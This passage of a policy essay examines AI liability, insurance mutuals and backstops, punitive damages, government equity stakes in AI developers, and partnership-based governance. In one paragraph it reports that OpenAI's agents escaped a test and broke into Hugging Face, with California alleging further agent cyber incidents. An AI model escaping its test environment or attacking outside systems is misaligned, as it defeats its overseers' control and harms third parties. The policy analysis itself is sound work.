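Trout also wants developers to be strictly and exclusively liable for the largest risks. Under strict liability, a victim doesn't have to prove that the developer was careless. Under exclusive liability, the victim can sue only the developer, not, say, the bank or hospital that used the model. Both rules would speed up claims and make them easier to insure. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* explains that the developer could usually recover money afterwards from others at fault. But victims would lose their claims against everyone else, so a low limit on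 the developer's liability would leave them worse off than under ordinary law. Removing the limit for a developer that broke safety rules or hid a danger would reduce the problem, though victims would have to prove the misconduct in court.

### A mutual insurer owned by the developers

In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, Trout, Rune Kvist and Dattani (2026) propose that the leading developers insure one another through a mutual. The mutual would enforce safety standards, have members review one another's incidents, and pay for safety research that all of them could use. All three authors work at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company.

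*Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout, Dattani and Kvist, takes its historical example from Philadelphia, where crowded wooden houses often burned. Benjamin Franklin founded a fire mutual there in 1752 that encouraged people to build in brick, taught them to prevent fires and improved firefighters' equipment. A careless neighbour could burn down a member's house as well as his own, so members had good reason to care about one another's habits.

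In a 2025 article, Trout doubts that a developers' mutual will form by itself and recommends a narrow insurance mandate to bring it about. The mandate would require a few major developers to insure against catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. He thinks a broad mandate with low coverage limits would do less good, because lawsuits and unhappy customers already discourage small, frequent product failures. He would not let a developer meet the mandate by insuring with its own subsidiary, because that would bring in no outside money and no independent inspector. If the developers wouldn't form a mutual, his second choice would be a pool that private insurers had to join.

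The mandate also stops the safest developer from leaving. In a voluntary mutual with a flat premium, that developer would pay for its rivals' risks. If it left, the average risk of the remaining members would rise, and so would their premiums, which would push out the next safest. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), a companion paper by Trout, gives this as one reason for compulsory insurance. It also predicts that insurers will share safety advice more freely if they aren't worried about rivals copying it or customers leaving.

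Another way to create a mutual is to make developers liable for one another's unpaid damages. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) calls this shared residual liability. If a developer with $20 billion caused $60 billion of damage, its four rivals would together owe the remaining $40 billion, or $10 billion each if they shared it equally. This risk would make developers want to monitor one another, and they might form a mutual to prepare for the cost. Large American law firms already insure one another through mutuals, even though they compete.

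The law firms' example weakens the objection that rivals can't run an insurer together, but doesn't fully answer it. A law firm can review another's mistake without learning how to take its clients, whereas an AI developer that inspected a rival's model might learn how to build a better one. The mutual could have its own engineers inspect models and keep their findings from members, though it would have to pay enough to compete with members for staff. Smaller developers might also fear that the mutual would refuse them cover to keep them out of the market, so antitrust authorities would have to watch its decisions closely.

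A mutual also can't pay out money its members don't have. After a $60 billion accident, investors might sell shares in every AI company, leaving the members least able to pay just when the mutual needed their money. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes that the mutual work with ordinary insurers and reinsurers but does not rely on them for most of the money.

#### Where a mutual would fit in a larger scheme

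The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, supported Trout's 2025 article, and one of its researchers contributed to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. The latter treats the mutual as one part of a system that could also include catastrophe bonds, special liability rules and a government backstop. Catastrophe bonds would probably play a minor role. They provide only about 0.5 per cent of cyber cover, and they are expensive because investors must put up all the money in advance. Investors also know much less than developers about the danger, so the price they demand would be a poor measure of it. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) adds that a bond might not pay if the disaster differed slightly from the one described in its terms.

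*Underwriting the Agent Economy* also argues that a backstop could limit the economic damage a disaster causes beyond its first victims. It puts the cost of the September 2001 attacks at about $150 billion in today's money, including lost economic output. Deaths and property damage accounted for only $56 billion of that. Fear kept people from spending, and the sudden loss of insurance grounded aircraft and stopped construction. If insurers refused to cover anything involving AI after a disaster, companies that had no part in it might have to switch off systems they depended on. A government that had already agreed to share the largest losses could keep insurance available, although it could do much less about the fear.

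### Estimating the damage in advance

Trout's fees and Stetler's layers both depend on how much a disaster would cost. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes that the government ask insurers about this cost every year, as the Treasury already does for terrorism.

Treasury officials specify each hypothetical attack, including its map coordinates and how many hours a cloud service is offline. An outside organisation combines the insurers' answers so that the Treasury can't see any one insurer's figures, and the Treasury compares the results with estimates from the states. All but the smallest insurers have had to take part since 2017, when the requirement probably covered more than 700 of them. Lloyd's of London runs similar exercises, but only 57 firms joined in 2023. In one modelled attack on nuclear power plants, total losses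 came to more than $240 billion.

Carpenter and colleagues expect that writing a detailed AI scenario would force officials to notice weaknesses they could fix now, such as hospitals that all rely on one cloud provider. They also think that asking insurers to price the scenario might calm exaggerated fears, because insurers estimate losses for a living and have their own money at stake.

The terrorism programme is weaker evidence for the exercise than they suggest. They point out that insurers considered terrorism uninsurable in 2001 and now sell cover throughout the country. But the exercise began only in 2016, about ten years after most policies had started covering terrorism again. The federal promise to share losses and the rule that insurers must offer the cover probably did much more to restore it.

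Insurers' answers could also be misleading for AI. Insurers can easily calculate what they would owe under their own policies, but many of those policies might exclude AI, so an insurer could truthfully report no loss from an accident that cost the public $60 billion. An AI version of the exercise would have to cover uninsured losses too, which requires economists and engineers as well as insurers. It would also need scenarios in which one failure causes others around the world. Carpenter and colleagues accept that these would be harder to describe than a single attack. Even rough figures would help to set the limits for each layer. The exercise would cost only a few million dollars a year and, unlike the other designs, wouldn't commit the government to paying for anything.

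### Punitive damages for near misses

In a 2024 paper on tort law, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed that courts award punitive damages, which are damages beyond what the victim lost, when a developer causes a small accident that could easily have been a catastrophe. The aim is to make developers pay for the risk of disasters too large for any of them to cover afterward.

Suppose a developer releases a model with a defect that has a 1 per cent chance of causing a $10 million accident and a 0.01 per cent chance of causing a $2 trillion catastrophe. The developer would be unable to pay the damages from the catastrophe. The expected damage from the catastrophe is 0.01 per cent of $2 trillion, or $200 million. For the developer to bear this cost through lawsuits over the smaller accident, a court would have to award $20 billion in punitive damages, because 1 per cent of $20 billion is $200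 million.

Trout makes four objections to this in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*:

- The idea is new and might violate the constitutional right to due process. The Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely be more than nine times the victim's compensation, and in this example they are 2,000 times.
- Small accidents that reveal the risk of a catastrophe may be hard to find.
- Judges and juries would estimate the risk inconsistently and without much of the available information.
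- Developers would get such a vague signal from these awards that they might find good lawyers a better investment than safety.

The legal objection is serious, but legislators could resolve it by passing a law that tells courts how to calculate the award. The objection about finding warning accidents is harder to answer. If a model helped someone make a biological weapon, there might be no warning before the first attack. When warnings do occur, though, a court can examine a real event, with documents and witnesses. Trout's experts have to judge a model that may not have caused any harm yet, so his complaint about poor estimates also applies to his own scheme.

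In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California has sued OpenAI over the attack and also alleges at least 80 other cyber incidents involving the company's agents (Grande 2026, *Calif. Sues OpenAI Over AI Agents' Attacks During Testing*). Under Weil's proposal, a court would also have to estimate the harm the same failure could have caused if the agents had broken into a hospital or a power company. OpenAI's experts and the state's would probably give estimates that differed a thousandfold.

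Punitive damages also deter less if the developer can't pay them in full. A company with $5 billion could pay only a quarter of the $20 billion award, so the deterrent would be only a quarter as strong as intended. Weil also supports compulsory liability insurance. In *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, published in AI Frontiers, he argues that private auditors who certify AI systems have no money at stake, whereas insurers lose money if they misjudge a developer. He compares them with car insurers, who pay for independent crash-safety ratings because they want accurate ones. The two policies work together only if the insurance covers punitive damages, which some American states forbid.

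### Disasters that leave no one to compensate

Nobody would be left to collect from a backstop after human extinction. Trout's fee would still discourage training runs that risked extinction, though he accepts that one could call the fee a tax. But the fee would depend on numbers that nobody can measure. If the government valued each of 8 billion lives at $10 million, extinction would cost $80 quadrillion. A 1 in 100 million chance of extinction would mean a fee of $800 million for one training run, and a 1 in a million chance would mean $80 billion. No survey of experts can reliably distinguish between those two probabilities.

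Some experts think the danger is far greater than either. *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, has called the chance that AI will wipe out humanity in the next decade low, but said it could be as high as 10 per cent. If the survey produced an estimate near that, no developer could pay the fee, so it would amount to a ban. A government that believed such an estimate would do better to prohibit the training run openly than to set a price for it.

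The fee and the promise to pay are both useful for disasters that most people would survive, but the payments might not reach many of the victims. A pandemic could kill millions in countries that had no part in the scheme. The law creating an American backstop would have to specify whether it covered foreign victims. If it did, taxpayers could owe far more than Congress had expected.

### The liability dispute of 2026

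Some people in the industry have asked for a federal liability backstop. Insurers cited by Hindustan Times put the largest developers' potential liabilities in the tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars. But the political debate in autumn 2026 was mostly about whether developers should be liable at all.

In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the House Financial Services Committee that the government should not give AI companies "a liability exemption, which is what they are asking for". FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* reports that he considered liability the best guarantee of safety. He told CNBC that the companies were warning of a 10 per cent chance of extinction while asking the government to remove their liability, and that the administration would not be their "liability shield".

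Bessent misdescribed the main request. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had just published an essay calling on developers to slow down. He asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" while the industry worked on voluntary standards. The waiver would have been from antitrust law, which can make it illegal for competitors to agree to slow down. It would not have reduced Anthropic's liability to anyone its models harmed. Bessent's complaint applied better to OpenAI, which had earlier backed an Illinois bill to limit liability for harm caused by AI.

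Neither company was asking for a backstop like the ones Trout and Stetler describe. An exemption or a limit on liability reduces what victims can claim, while a liability backstop adds money to pay them. Bessent rejected both ideas when he said, in Pringle's account, that the government could not absolve the companies and take responsibility itself. But the government can pay victims without absolving anyone if it takes over their claims against the developer.

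Relying on liability also assumes that courts can determine who is responsible. Eastland (2026), in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that Bessent and David Sacks consider existing liability law more effective than new rules. Legal experts told her that existing law may be too weak, and that there is little precedent for who pays when an AI agent causes harm. Both the developer and the customer who instructs the agent shape its behavior. Several senators from both parties want to resolve the question by imposing civil and criminal liability on makers and users of advanced AI, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Clearer law would help victims of moderate accidents most, since it can't make a judgment-proof developer pay in full.

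The administration's own position became less clear in the autumn. On 9 October its AI task force warned developers that it would not tolerate late reporting or a failure to take responsibility for incidents. In November the same task force encouraged regulators to be more lenient about cyberattacks, and accounts differ on who would benefit:

- Geller, in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*, quotes guidance about organisations that recently had "reasonable protections in place". It encourages agencies not to take enforcement action against companies whose defences AI has overwhelmed.
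- CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that the task force discussed on 12 November how providers of critical infrastructure could report attacks and weaknesses without fear of legal consequences.
- Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, relaying Bloomberg, describes limits on liability for 12 months, possibly longer, intended to encourage AI companies to report serious incidents.

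Geller's account is the best guide because it quotes the guidance. By that account, the relief is for companies that suffer an attack, such as a bank or a hospital, and not for a developer whose agent carries one out, though a developer could benefit if its own systems were hacked. The relief concerns action by regulators, so it would not stop a bank's customers from suing the bank or the developer. It is therefore much narrower than the exemption Bessent had refused, but it reduces the pressure on companies to improve their defences.

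On 3 December the Department of Justice (2026) published guidance on how prosecutors will judge the compliance programmes of companies that develop or use AI. The department said it would prosecute misconduct but would not be a "general regulator" of AI (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*). It expects companies to have strong internal controls and to find and fix problems quickly. The threat of prison may deter executives who don't fear bankruptcy, but prosecution does not create a fund for victims.

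A federal backstop has little political support for now. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* compares it with private pools, mutuals and catastrophe bonds. The paper finds that a federal backstop could cover the largest losses but has the weakest political prospects, because no AI disaster has yet forced the government and insurers to agree on one. Congress passed the terrorism insurance scheme 14 months after the attacks of September 2001. If it also waits for a disaster before creating an AI backstop, the victims will depend on whatever aid Congress approves afterwards, and the developer will have paid nothing towards that aid in advance.

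## Government as owner or controller

Congress has not agreed to cover AI developers' losses, but since 2025 the federal government has acquired shares in dozens of companies without a new law. It could try the same with AI developers. Shares would give the public part of the gains if a developer succeeded, and perhaps some say in how it behaved. But a 10% stake can come with almost no influence, and a government can give orders to a company without owning any of it.

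The table runs from the least power to the most.

| Form | What the government can do | Legal basis in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Passive shares | Share in gains and losses | No general law, but some spending laws are broad enough to allow it |
| Public wealth fund | Hold shares for citizens and pay them the returns | None without a new act of Congress |
| Board seat | See confidential information and vote on major decisions | The company's consent, or a new law |
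| Golden share | Veto certain decisions | Consent, usually as a condition of a foreign takeover |
| Compulsory orders | Make a company serve the government first | Defense Production Act |
| Temporary control | Run the company and later give it back | Laws for banks and a few other cases, but none written for AI developers |
| Nationalisation | Own and run the company permanently | A new act of Congress, with compensation for the owners |

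### Passive shares and the Intel deal

President Trump's favourite example of a public stake is the one in the chip maker Intel. Under the CHIPS Act, which subsidises American chip factories, the Biden administration had awarded Intel up to $7.865 billion, payable as it finished construction or met production targets. In August 2025 the Trump administration dropped the targets and paid the outstanding $5.7 billion at once in return for shares, according to Kasanmascheff's *How Trump Used Chip Funding to Secure a U.S. Stake in Intel*. The deal also covered $3.2 billion for work on chips for the government under the Secure Enclave programme. For the total of $8.9 billion, Intel agreed to issue 433.3 million shares at $20.47 each, or 9.9 per cent of the company.

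The government does not have all of these shares yet. Intel set aside about 159 million and releases them as it receives the Secure Enclave payments. Kasanmascheff reports that Intel released only about 24 million in the first nine months of 2026.

The government's stake in Intel gives it no board seat and no right to inside information. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing for investors, adds that the Commerce Department must vote as the board recommends, except on matters such as a proposal that would damage Intel's relationship with the government. The department can also buy another 240.5 million shares at $20 each, but only if Intel's ownership of its chip-making business falls below 51 per cent. If the shares were trading at $80, that purchase would give the government $14.4 billion at the other shareholders' expense. Intel therefore has a strong reason not to sell its factories, even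 though the government can't formally forbid a sale.

The stake was worth $36 billion in April 2026, a paper gain of $27 billion, according to The Business Times' *Trump administration weighs taking Nvidia stake*. But to get it, the government dropped the construction targets as well as its rights to reclaim an earlier $2.2 billion grant and to share in unexpectedly high profits, as Fortune (2026) reports. Taxpayers now have a weaker claim to the factories that Congress wanted to pay for.

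The legal basis for the government's stake in Intel is uncertain. Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* explains that the CHIPS Act neither authorises nor forbids taking shares. The Act lets the Commerce Department give financial assistance and make contracts on terms it considers appropriate. In 2022 Senators Sanders and Warren proposed an amendment requiring companies that received grants to give the government shares, but the Senate did not adopt it. The Council on Foreign Relations calls the administration's reading of laws like this one potentially illegal, and Intel warned its investors that a court or Congress might declare the deal void.

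Lawfare predicted few lawsuits because a company that has agreed to give the government shares is unlikely to challenge the deal. However, an Intel shareholder has sued the company's board for agreeing to such a deal. According to The Daily Beast's *Trump Team’s Secret Ultimatum Exposed in Court*, notes of a call show that a Commerce Department lawyer warned Intel not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". He said the board could refuse, but that refusal would have consequences he couldn't predict. Intel's lawyers reply that the company negotiated a deal that benefited both sides. A judge will hear the case on 10 December (Stan, 2026, *‘Rejection will have consequences’*).

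By December 2026 the government had stakes in 41 companies, according to a Cato Institute count cited in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. They include makers of chips, magnets and quantum computers. The government could not easily acquire shares in OpenAI or Anthropic the way it did in Intel, because neither has a large unpaid CHIPS grant to exchange for them. A Republican bill, the DPA Modernization Act, would give future deals a firmer basis by writing the practice of taking stakes into law, according to Reason's *Trump Keeps Taking Equity Shares of Private Companies* (2026).

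### Proposals for a public wealth fund

In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would give every American "a stake in AI-driven economic growth" (quoted in Thubron, *US government could take a stake in OpenAI*). The fund would invest in AI developers and in other companies that use AI, and could pay the returns to households. OpenAI did not specify where the fund's money would come from.

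In early 2025, Altman pitched Trump the idea of giving the government shares in OpenAI, according to NOTUS's *Trump’s Plan to Meet With AI Companies Was News to AI Companies*. In July 2026, the *Financial Times* reported early discussions about a 5 per cent stake. Financial Express' *Trump asked Intel for 10% of the company* values the stake at $42.6 billion, based on a company valuation of $852 billion. Altman also wanted other leading developers to contribute similar stakes. Anthropic and the administration denied discussing a stake in Anthropic.

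Senator Bernie Sanders's American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would require certain AI companies to transfer half of their equity to a public fund overseen by a seven-member commission. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) explains that the fund would have voting rights and board seats, and would pay money directly to the public as it grew.

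Sanders's plan is a one-time tax that companies would pay in stock instead of cash. A company with 100 million shares could pay it by issuing another 100 million to the fund, which would reduce its existing owners' stake from 100% to 50%. The Congressional Research Service says companies or their shareholders might challenge this as unconstitutional. The government normally has to compensate people for property it takes but not for taxes it collects, so a court would have to decide whether the transfer was a tax.

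Even very large stakes would give each citizen a modest sum. A 5 per cent stake in OpenAI would be worth about $125 per American, and a fund that paid out 4 per cent of its value a year would send each person $5. If the same fund held half of OpenAI, it would send each person about $50 a year. The payments would be larger if the company grew or if several companies contributed.

Anthropic has suggested sharing the gains without public ownership. It is exploring a "digital dividend", which CNA describes as payments to Americans funded by taxes on the AI sector. The government would gain no votes or vetoes, and it would own no shares whose price it had to consider.

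Trump has encouraged the idea of public stakes without settling on a plan. In early June 2026, he said of giving Americans pieces of AI companies, "It would be a beautiful thing" (Axios, *Trump*, 2026). *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that he also said he and Sanders were not very far apart on some of the economics. In July he defended the Intel deal as "very American". Asked in late September why the government did not take shares in the leading AI developers, he answered, "I might. Maybe I could do that," but he ruled out nationalising them in the same interview (Stan, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026).

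According to Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’*, the president said in November that he had considered a stake in Nvidia and that it was "probably not too late", but he had not raised it with the company. By early December, no stake in Nvidia, OpenAI or Anthropic had been announced, and Congress had not passed Sanders's bill.

### Board seats and golden shares

Directors help choose the chief executive and approve major plans, and they see information that ordinary shareholders don't. No general American law lets the government appoint directors to a private company. Directors must normally act in the interests of the company and its shareholders, so a public director who wanted a profitable but dangerous model withdrawn might face a conflict of duties. Sanders's bill could address this by defining what the public directors are for.

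A golden share lets its holder veto certain decisions, however small the holder's financial stake. The US government got one in U.S. Steel in 2025 as a condition of letting the Japanese company Nippon Steel buy the company. For example, the government can veto moving U.S. Steel abroad or cutting planned investments. In September 2025, U.S. Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel at an Illinois plant, reportedly after the commerce secretary threatened to use the share.

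The legal basis for the golden share was section 721 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the government set conditions on foreign takeovers that threaten national security. Lawfare notes that the section doesn't mention golden shares but does allow "any agreement or condition" that reduces the risk. The government couldn't use it on a developer that had no foreign buyer. To veto the sale of OpenAI's model weights, for example, it would need OpenAI's consent or a new law.

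China makes more use of small stakes with special rights. In 2021 a company owned by Chinese state bodies bought 1 per cent of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, which runs TikTok and develops AI models. The purchase allowed the state-owned company to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors. This stake gives the Chinese government more formal power than the US government gets from 9.9 per cent of Intel. The stake may not be the Chinese government's main source of influence, though, since it can also put pressure on companies through regulators and the Communist Party.

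Chinese government funds also back AI companies when they are young. Among companies that received both public and private venture capital, 71 per cent got the public money first, according to a study cited by the Congressional Research Service. Britain launched a £500 million fund for AI start-ups in 2026. Both governments can influence young companies with sums that would make little difference to OpenAI.

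### Compulsory orders

The Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 during the Korean War, lets the president make companies accept government orders and fill them before anyone else's. Trump used it in 2020 to order General Motors to make ventilators. The government could use it to move its orders for chips or computing ahead of those of a developer's other customers. Most of the Act's powers expire unless Congress renews them.

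It is less clear that the government could force a developer to change its product. In February 2026 the Pentagon reportedly threatened to use the Act to make Anthropic supply its model without the company's limits on military use. The Pentagon instead designated the company a supply-chain risk. A court might treat a demand for Anthropic's existing model as an ordinary priority order, but a demand for a version without safeguards as an order to create a product Anthropic doesn't sell.

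Compulsory orders under the Defense Production Act could also leave victims worse off. The Act protects companies from paying damages for harm that results from complying with an order, but it does not make the government pay instead. In the 1960s, chemical companies made the herbicide Agent Orange under orders backed by the Act. Veterans who blamed it for illnesses sued, and the companies settled for $180 million. Two of the companies asked the government to reimburse their share, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1996 that it did not have to. If an AI developer caused a disaster while following an order, it might therefore escape liability without the government having to compensate the victims.

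### Temporary control and nationalisation

During the First World War the US government took over the country's railways, ran them for just over two years, paid their owners rent, and then gave them back. In 1952 President Truman seized the steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The owners sued, and the Supreme Court ruled against the seizure because no law authorised it.

Congress has since written takeover laws for particular industries, such as the one regulators used on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, but none for AI developers. A rarely used part of the Military Selective Service Act lets the president take over a plant whose owner refuses certain military procurement orders. Congress wrote it for factories and mines. It might cover a data centre, but it is a poor fit for a model that runs in many data centres at once, and it can't make the developer's researchers stay.

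To nationalise a healthy developer, Congress would have to pass a law and compensate the owners. At the $1.5 trillion valuation of its November listing, Anthropic would cost about a fifth of yearly federal spending. A bankrupt developer would be much cheaper because its shares would be almost worthless. Congress created Amtrak in 1970 after most private passenger railways had come close to bankruptcy. Financial failure could likewise make public ownership of an AI developer practical, even for politicians unwilling to buy a successful one.

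### Sharing the gains as well as the losses

Supporters of public stakes argue that taxpayers will bear some of the losses if AI goes badly, so they should share the gains if it goes well. Suppose the government lends a developer $20 billion at the Treasury's own borrowing rate. If there is a 10 per cent chance of losing the whole loan, the expected loss is $2 billion. Suppose the government also receives shares that will be worth $5 billion if the company survives and nothing if it fails. The shares have an expected value of $4.5 billion, so taxpayers gain $2.5 billion on average.

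This is a good argument for demanding shares when the government provides a loan or a rescue, as it did with AIG and General Motors. It applies less directly to OpenAI's offer, because the government would receive shares without having openly promised anything. Proponents also argue that AI relies heavily on data the public created, and they compare that data to Alaska's oil, which belongs to the state's residents. The Alaska Permanent Fund invests oil revenue and pays each resident a yearly dividend.

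Shares in a developer would be a poor way to save for an AI disaster. If OpenAI caused a $100 billion accident, the government's $42.6 billion stake could lose most of its value just when victims needed help. A fund could avoid this by gradually selling its AI shares and buying other assets. OpenAI's proposal calls for diversified investments, although a serious AI crash could reduce their value too.

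### Regulating a company the government partly owns

A government that owns part of a developer loses money when it restrains that developer. If a new safety rule reduced OpenAI's value by 10 per cent, a 5 per cent public stake would lose about $4.3 billion. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) notes that even 2 per cent of a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion, which would give the government a financial incentive to help the company grow. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute worries that officials would consider what makes the investment pay off instead of what protects the public.

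The government already has a larger interest in AI companies' profits through taxes than it would have through a small stake. Suppose a rule reduced OpenAI's yearly profit by $10 billion. With corporate tax at 21 per cent, the Treasury would lose $2.1 billion. Shareholders would lose the other $7.9 billion, of which a government with a 5 per cent stake would bear about $400 million. If tax revenue doesn't stop the government from regulating AI, a small stake should not change much.

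The bigger danger is favouritism. If OpenAI loses $10 billion of profit to a rival, tax revenue stays about the same, but the government's stake in OpenAI loses value. The government therefore has a reason to favour OpenAI when it awards contracts, approves exports or investigates accidents. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute compares the government in this position to a referee with "a personal stake in the teams". Equal stakes in all the leading developers would reduce this problem, as Altman's proposal might, but the government would still gain from protecting them against newcomers.

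Politicians may also care more about a share price than about tax revenue. Trump regularly boasts of the money the government has made on Intel, while Intel's tax payments get no such attention. The president has personal interests as well. Fortune reports that accounts in his name began buying Intel shares in March, months after the government's stake had pushed up the price. Nobody has alleged insider trading, and the White House says his assets are in a trust that his children manage.

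Some rules could make public stakes safer. Employ America's *Evaluating a new tool* would ask whether each deal has a defensible legal basis and a clear purpose, whether another tool would work better, and whether the government has planned its exit. The government's stake in Intel does badly on this test because its legal basis is disputed, the original grant was arguably a better tool for getting factories built, and the government may sell its shares after a year but does not have to. A stake in an AI developer would also need managers who don't answer to the developer's regulators, and a ban on those regulators considering its share price.

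### Whether a 5 per cent stake would lead to a rescue

*The Doomsday Moat*, an essay from the blog Notes from the Circus, argues that OpenAI's offer would set up a future bailout, because the government would come to depend on the company's survival. Fortune (2026) calls a stake in companies that lose tens of billions of dollars a year "a bailout in a blazer". The phrase fits only if the government pays for the shares, since OpenAI would receive no public money for donated ones.

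A shareholder has no legal duty to pay a company's debts and can lose no more than its stake. Protecting a $42.6 billion stake in OpenAI would also be a weak financial reason for the government to rescue the company. Suppose OpenAI collapses and the government can restore its full value of $852 billion by giving it $100 billion. The government would recover its $42.6 billion stake but still be $57.4 billion worse off, while private shareholders would gain $809.4 billion. OpenAI has since sought a valuation of $1.4 trillion, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. At that valuation, the stake would be worth $70 billion, which is still less than the $100 billion rescue.

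The government has let a company fail while owning a stake in it. In December 2008 the Treasury bought $2.33 billion of preferred shares in CIT, a large lender to small businesses. CIT asked for more help the following summer, and the government refused. The company went bankrupt that November, and taxpayers lost the whole investment. The government kept increasing its support for AIG after taking a majority stake, but it was trying to protect the financial system and would have had that reason even without the shares.

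A small stake might still make lenders think a rescue more likely. For the developer in the earlier example, which owes $100 billion and whose lenders expect to lose $3 billion a year, a 10-percentage-point increase in the chance of rescue would save about $300 million a year. Even if it lasted forever, that saving would be worth only about $6 billion today at a 5 per cent discount rate. OpenAI would be paying $42.6 billion for it, so cheaper borrowing probably isn't the main attraction, but better relations with the government might be. Financial Express says the plan aimed to ease regulatory tensions, after the administration had reportedly delayed the release of some advanced models.

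With Sanders's 50 per cent stake, by contrast, a $100 billion rescue that restored OpenAI's full value in the same example would be worth $426 billion to the public fund. Officials would have a financial reason to attempt it even if they thought it had only a one-in-four chance of success. Public directors would also share the blame for the collapse, and millions of people would see their dividends fall. A stake that large could create the implicit guarantee that critics fear from OpenAI's much smaller offer.

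### Whether national security will lead to state control

Some people expect the government to take control of the leading developers even if none ever needs money. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued this in an influential 2024 series of essays. He claimed that AI will become powerful enough to decide wars, that a start-up can't protect it from foreign spies, and that once officials understand this, they will not leave decisions about it to a private company. He expected some form of government project by 2027 or 2028, perhaps run through close contracts with developers instead of formal nationalisation.

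Alex Karp, the chief executive of the defence software company Palantir, warned other technology executives in June 2026 that people who want to nationalise AI developers had the momentum. There is a precedent in nuclear energy. Congress gave the government a monopoly on nuclear weapons material in 1946 and did not allow private power reactors until 1954.

The strongest objection is that the government can get much of the control it wants without owning or running anything. In 2026 it imposed export controls on Anthropic and designated the company a supply-chain risk, treatment that Axios (2026) says the government usually reserves for foreign adversaries. OpenAI delayed the broad release of a model at the government's request. Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive in November after Trump publicly urged it to. The board said that input from senior officials had reassured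 it about national security. The government owned no part of any of these companies. Voluntary security agreements could extend its influence.

Nuclear weapons also differ from AI in how they began. The government paid for the first ones, employed or contracted the people who built them, and had no private market to disrupt. AI developers already have more than a billion users and trillions of dollars of private investment, and many of their researchers could quit if the government took over.

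A single government project would also concentrate power. Competing companies, their employees and the courts now place some limits on what a president can do with advanced AI. If one secret project had the best models, fewer people could refuse an order or reveal an abuse. Better protection against theft might justify some of that risk. But a military project is not necessarily safer, since fear of losing to China could push officials to take the same shortcuts that competition encourages companies to take.

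The events of 2026 point more toward growing state control than toward public ownership. A war, or the theft of a dangerous model, could change that quickly. If the government then ran a developer itself, accident victims might find it harder to get compensation. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the government for its employees' negligence, but generally not over policy decisions, such as a decision to deploy a model despite known risks. Congress would have to create a separate fund for the victims.

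## Governing AI developers by partnership

A government can also influence AI developers by agreement, without owning shares in them or giving them orders. In partnership-based policy, officials and developers work out the policy and carry it out together. Under a binding rule, the state alone writes the standard, checks that companies meet it, and deals with those that don't. In a partnership, developers do some of this work and can often refuse to take part.

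| Form | Who writes the standard | Who checks | What happens after a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitment | Officials and companies, usually in general terms | Often nobody, sometimes an auditor the company hires | Bad publicity |
| Testing agreement | Government testers choose the tests, and the company decides what to fix | Government testers | Usually no legal penalty |
| Security clearinghouse | Officials and members agree how to report software flaws | Officials confirm each flaw | Usually nothing |
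| Supervised self-regulatory body | The industry, with a regulator's approval | The body's own inspectors | Fines or expulsion |
| Licensed private regulators | Competing private organisations | The same organisations | Loss of a legal protection |

American finance has a well-developed system of supervised self-regulation. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body, inspects brokerages and can fine or expel them. Brokerages that deal with the public must join, and a federal agency must approve most of the body's rules. AI has no equivalent. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large developers, helps its members share safety information, but no law requires a developer to join.

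### Why a government might choose partnership

Developers hold most of the information that a regulator would need, including what a model did in training, which safeguards failed and which problems engineers haven't solved. An inspector with legal powers can demand documents but has to know which ones to ask for. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Dean Ball (2025) adds that developers may hold back information if they fear a regulator will use it against them. Antitrust law also discourages them from sharing it with rivals. Ball, then a fellow at Fathom, the nonprofit that promotes licensed private auditors, thinks a neutral private body could deal with both problems.

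Rules for AI also go out of date quickly. The EU's rules on systemic risk cover models that take more than 10^25 operations to train, but Ball estimates that AI methods become about 400 per cent more efficient each year. At that rate, a model just over the threshold this year would take about a fifth as many operations to train next year and fall below it. Ball notes that many such thresholds would also have missed the first reasoning models, which were among the most capable in the world but gained their abilities from a new kind of training.

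Cooperation can also begin without legislation. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave agencies 30 days to create a clearinghouse for software flaws and 60 days to design a voluntary scheme for testing models before release (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). Ball doubts that Congress would give a new regulator enough money even if it created one. He observes that the bureau that enforces export controls on AI chips is short of funds and uses outdated computers, despite support from both parties.

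These are good reasons to involve developers in writing standards and to revise the standards often, but weaker reasons to let developers decide whether to comply, because a government could consult them about a standard and then enforce it. Officials can also abandon anything they started without Congress as easily as they started it.

### Testing agreements

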